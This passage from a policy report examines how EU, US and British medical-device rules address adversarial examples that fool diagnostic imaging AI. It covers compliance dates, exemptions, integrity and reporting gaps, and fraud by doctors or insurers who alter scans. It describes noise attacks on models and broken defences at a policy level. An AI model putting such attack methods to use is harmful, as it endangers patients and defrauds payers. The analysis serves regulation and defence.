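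| Why the system is high-risk | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Its use is on a list in Annex III, such as deciding who qualifies for public benefits | 2 December 2027 |
| It is, or is a safety component of, a product covered by the laws in Annex I, and that product needs an outside assessment | 2 August 2028 |

Medical devices belong in the second row. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, the political agreement of May 2026 settled that AI medical devices fall under both the AI Act's high-risk rules and the EU's existing device regulations. Legislators had considered leaving some industries to their own product laws, but the European Parliament and the Council of the European Union did this only for machinery.

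The date for medical devices is therefore 2 August 2028, a year later than under the original Act. August 2026 was the original date for the Annex III uses, although the *News AI Digital Health Newsletter* from MedTech Europe, the industry's trade association, describes the change as a delay from that date. From August 2028, manufacturers will have to manage risks, control the quality of their training data, keep technical records and logs, allow for human oversight and meet Article 15. The device regulations already require them to protect software against unauthorised access, but do not name adversarial examples.

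The outside assessment comes from a notified body, an organisation that a government has designated to check products before sale. The EU device rules generally require this assessment for diagnostic software, so most imaging AI of the kind researchers have attacked will be high-risk.

Some emergency software may have to comply sooner. Annex III includes systems that triage emergency patients, and a program that moves suspected brain bleeds up the queue might fall under that listing as well as being a medical device. Under the Omnibus, the manufacturer should then follow the assessment procedure for devices, but that does not by itself settle which compliance date applies.

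#### Devices that may never have to comply

A product already on the market before the new requirements apply to it is exempt until its design changes significantly. The European Parliament and the Council of the European Union explain that the exemption covers the type and model, so a company that lawfully sold one unit before then may keep selling others of the same design without meeting the requirements. Only systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline, 2 August 2030.

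A manufacturer that launches a chest X-ray classifier in July 2028 could sell it for years without showing that it meets Article 15, if its customers are private clinics and the design stays the same. The exemption may also discourage companies from retraining old models to resist attacks, if the retraining counts as a significant change and triggers the full set of duties.

These duties could shrink. By 2 August 2027, the European Commission must specify where manufacturers may skip parts of the high-risk rules, including Article 15, because their own product law gives equal or better protection. The Commission must not lower the overall level of protection. The device regulations don't name adversarial examples, so their wording alone would make it hard to justify dropping the part of Article 15 that does.

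The Commission's separate plan to revise the device rules goes further. It would move medical devices to the part of Annex I where the high-risk requirements do not apply directly, according to Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation*. Machinery has already moved there, but legislators ordered the Commission to write matching AI requirements into the machinery rules by August 2028. Without a similar order for devices, the EU could lose its explicit duty to address adversarial examples in medical imaging before that duty takes effect.

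MedTech Europe (2026), which represents the companies that would bear the cost, argued in March that neither August 2027 nor August 2028 was realistic for manufacturers that have to satisfy both sets of rules. But the lack of finished standards is a real difficulty, because manufacturers can't easily prove that they have done enough against adversarial examples until a standard defines what is required.

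The Omnibus allows notified bodies designated under the device rules to assess high-risk AI, under certain conditions, for 18 months after it took effect. That period ends in January 2028, about six months before the duties begin for devices. After that, a body will need a designation under the AI Act, and a shortage of designated bodies could cause further delay.

### The United Kingdom and voluntary standards

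The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical devices in Great Britain under regulations from 2002, long before anyone described adversarial examples in neural networks. Manufacturers must make safe products and report serious incidents, but the regulations contain nothing like Article 15. RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI* reports that British and American officials discussed rules better suited to generative AI at a conference in Boston in October 2026, so both countries were still developing their approach.

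The MHRA, the FDA and Health Canada agreed on ten principles of good machine-learning practice for medical devices in 2021. An international forum of device regulators issued its own version in 2025. The 2021 principles include "robust cybersecurity practices", measures to ensure the authenticity and integrity of data, testing under clinically relevant conditions, and monitoring after release. None of them is specifically about adversarial examples, and a developer could read "clinically relevant conditions" as excluding deliberate attacks.

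*Adversarial Machine Learning*, a 2025 taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), provides terms that the principles lack. It classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, and by the stage of the model's life cycle at which they occur. It calls attacks that use adversarial examples "evasion" and treats instructions hidden in a model's input as a separate attack on generative systems. The taxonomy is voluntary, but it would be useful in a device application, because a manufacturer that reports resistance to "black-box evasion" should then have to state whether the attacker knew the network's architecture.

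The American College of Radiology (ACR) and the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine (SIIM) published cybersecurity guidelines in 2025 for radiology department staff and IT staff. Healthcare in Europe's *Radiology vs. ransomware* (2026) reports that four of the authors presented them at SIIM's 2026 meeting. The presenters divided the safeguards into physical, technical and administrative ones, and recommended continuous monitoring and regular training.

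Reza Forghani, a neuroradiologist, warned that staff should never load the contents of a USB drive or a patient's disc into the hospital's system without a careful review. This advice applies directly to altered scans, because a disc is one of the few ways a patient could deliver a scan that he has changed himself. However, Forghani was concerned about stolen data and malware, and a virus scanner would not detect a problem with a disc that held only a doctored image.

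Forghani also warned that AI could add or remove artefacts in images. But ransomware dominated the discussion, as it dominates the recorded attacks. Healthcare in Europe cites an FBI count of 460 ransomware attacks on American healthcare organisations in 2025. Po-Hao Chen, who chairs SIIM's security committee, said that attacks on radiology departments had grown exponentially since 2000, but acknowledged that there are no published data on successful attacks. His claim may be right, but without data a department can't use it to decide how much of its security budget should go to protecting images from alteration.

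### How the rules compare

The rules that address devices directly differ in four respects that matter for adversarial examples.

| | Threat model | Robustness tests | Image integrity | Incident reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Recommended | General security tests recommended, usually run by the manufacturer and reviewed by the FDA | Checks on incoming data recommended | Required for serious harm and some malfunctions |
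| EU, from August 2028 | Risk management required, but no threat model by name | Protection against adversarial examples required where appropriate, with assessment by a notified body | No specific duty to sign or hash images | Required for serious harm under the device rules |
| Great Britain | No specific duty | No specific duty | No specific duty | Required for serious incidents |
| 2021 good-practice principles | Not mentioned | Testing in clinical conditions, without reference to attacks | Data authenticity and integrity recommended | Monitoring recommended |

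The EU imposes a stronger duty to defend the model than the United States, which gives better instructions on how to think about an attacker. Neither requires an independent laboratory to attack the product with full access to its weights. In both systems, the manufacturer normally designs the tests, and the FDA or, in the EU, the notified body examines the results. The FDA wants manufacturers to state how independent their testers are from the developers, and accepts that outside testers may sometimes be necessary.

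Tramèr and colleagues broke defences from peer-reviewed papers, which is a reason to doubt tests that manufacturers run on their own products. A reviewer who receives only a summary of a company's tests is unlikely to do better than the scientists who reviewed those papers.

The rules leave a gap in protecting image integrity because different companies may supply the scanner, the PACS and the AI software, and signing images requires all three to cooperate. FDA calls security a responsibility shared among manufacturers, hospitals and others, but it addresses its recommendations to the manufacturer of each device. The company that makes the AI software can't force a hospital to buy scanners that sign images. The 2019 hash proposal would have made the organisation that captures an image responsible for protecting its integrity, which no rule in the table does.

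#### Why reports would probably miss an attack

American manufacturers must tell the FDA when a device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned in a way that could do so if it happened again. Hospitals must also report device-related deaths and serious injuries. In Europe, manufacturers report serious incidents under the device regulations, and the AI Act largely leaves reports of physical harm to those regulations.

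These reporting duties begin when someone connects the harm to the device. Since a successful noise attack looks like an ordinary AI error, the manufacturer could reasonably treat a missed cancer as part of the error rate it disclosed before authorisation. If the radiologist catches the cancer the AI missed, nobody has been harmed and there may be nothing to report.

To detect the attack, someone would have to keep the exact file the software processed and compare it with the original. The AI Act will require high-risk systems to keep logs, but a log can record the time and the result without storing the image. A rule could require hospitals or manufacturers to keep a hash of every processed image, which would take little storage and let investigators check whether the image matched the original.

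### Payers' software and dishonest providers

The fraud that Finlayson and colleagues described mostly falls outside these rules. Section 524B applies to medical devices, which under American law do not include software for administrative tasks such as processing claims and determining eligibility for benefits. A program that reads a photograph to confirm a melanoma is harder to classify, because software that diagnoses is normally a device. An insurer could argue that it uses the program to decide a payment, not to diagnose or treat anyone. If that argument succeeded, the insurer would not have to submit a threat model to the FDA.

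The FDA's guidance leaves a gap even for software that is clearly a device. The FDA notes that some security risks, such as business risks, fall outside its assessment of safety and effectiveness. An insurer's loss from a false claim looks like a business risk. A patient who undergoes needless surgery because of the same claim is physically harmed, but a manufacturer whose threat model covers only network intruders might never examine that harm.

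Existing rules on payers' AI address a different danger, that software will wrongly refuse care. Since 2025, for example, California has required a licensed clinician to make any decision to deny treatment as medically unnecessary when an insurer uses AI in its reviews. Medicare's WISeR programme has a similar safeguard. A dishonest doctor wants an approval, though, and neither safeguard requires a person to review approvals.

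The EU's list of high-risk uses includes public authorities' decisions on eligibility for health services, and risk assessment and pricing in health and life insurance. It does not include a private insurer's check of whether an image supports a claim. From December 2027, a public health insurer might therefore need its software to meet Article 15, while a private insurer running the same program might not.

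Article 15 also does not clearly cover a dishonest doctor. It requires systems to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their output, but the dermatologist, unlike an intruder, has permission to send the photograph. A manufacturer could therefore argue that it need not protect against a doctor's altered images. A regulator could still insist on that protection, because the article's wording on adversarial examples is not limited to unauthorised third parties.

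Fraud law applies more directly to the doctor. The False Claims Act penalises anyone who knowingly submits a false claim to a government programme, and a separate federal offence of health care fraud also covers fraud against private insurers. Neither depends on the technique used, so a doctor who adds noise to a photograph to get paid for removing a harmless mole is as guilty as one who bills for a visit that never happened. The noise would also help prosecutors prove intent.

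Slee's honest workaround is a harder case. If the mole is a melanoma, the claim for removing it is true even though the photograph has been altered. But federal law also makes it a crime to knowingly use a materially false document in connection with payment for health care, and a secretly altered photograph might qualify. An insurer that altered images to avoid paying could be committing the same offence, which partly answers Slee's complaint that the 2019 recommendations neglected insurers.

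The FDA also requires drug companies to keep secure, time-stamped audit trails for many of the electronic records they maintain for the agency, so that inspectors can see who changed a record and when. An audit trail would show that a sponsor had added noise to trial scans inside such a system, but changes made before the scans entered it would be detectable only if the hospital had kept the originals or their hashes.
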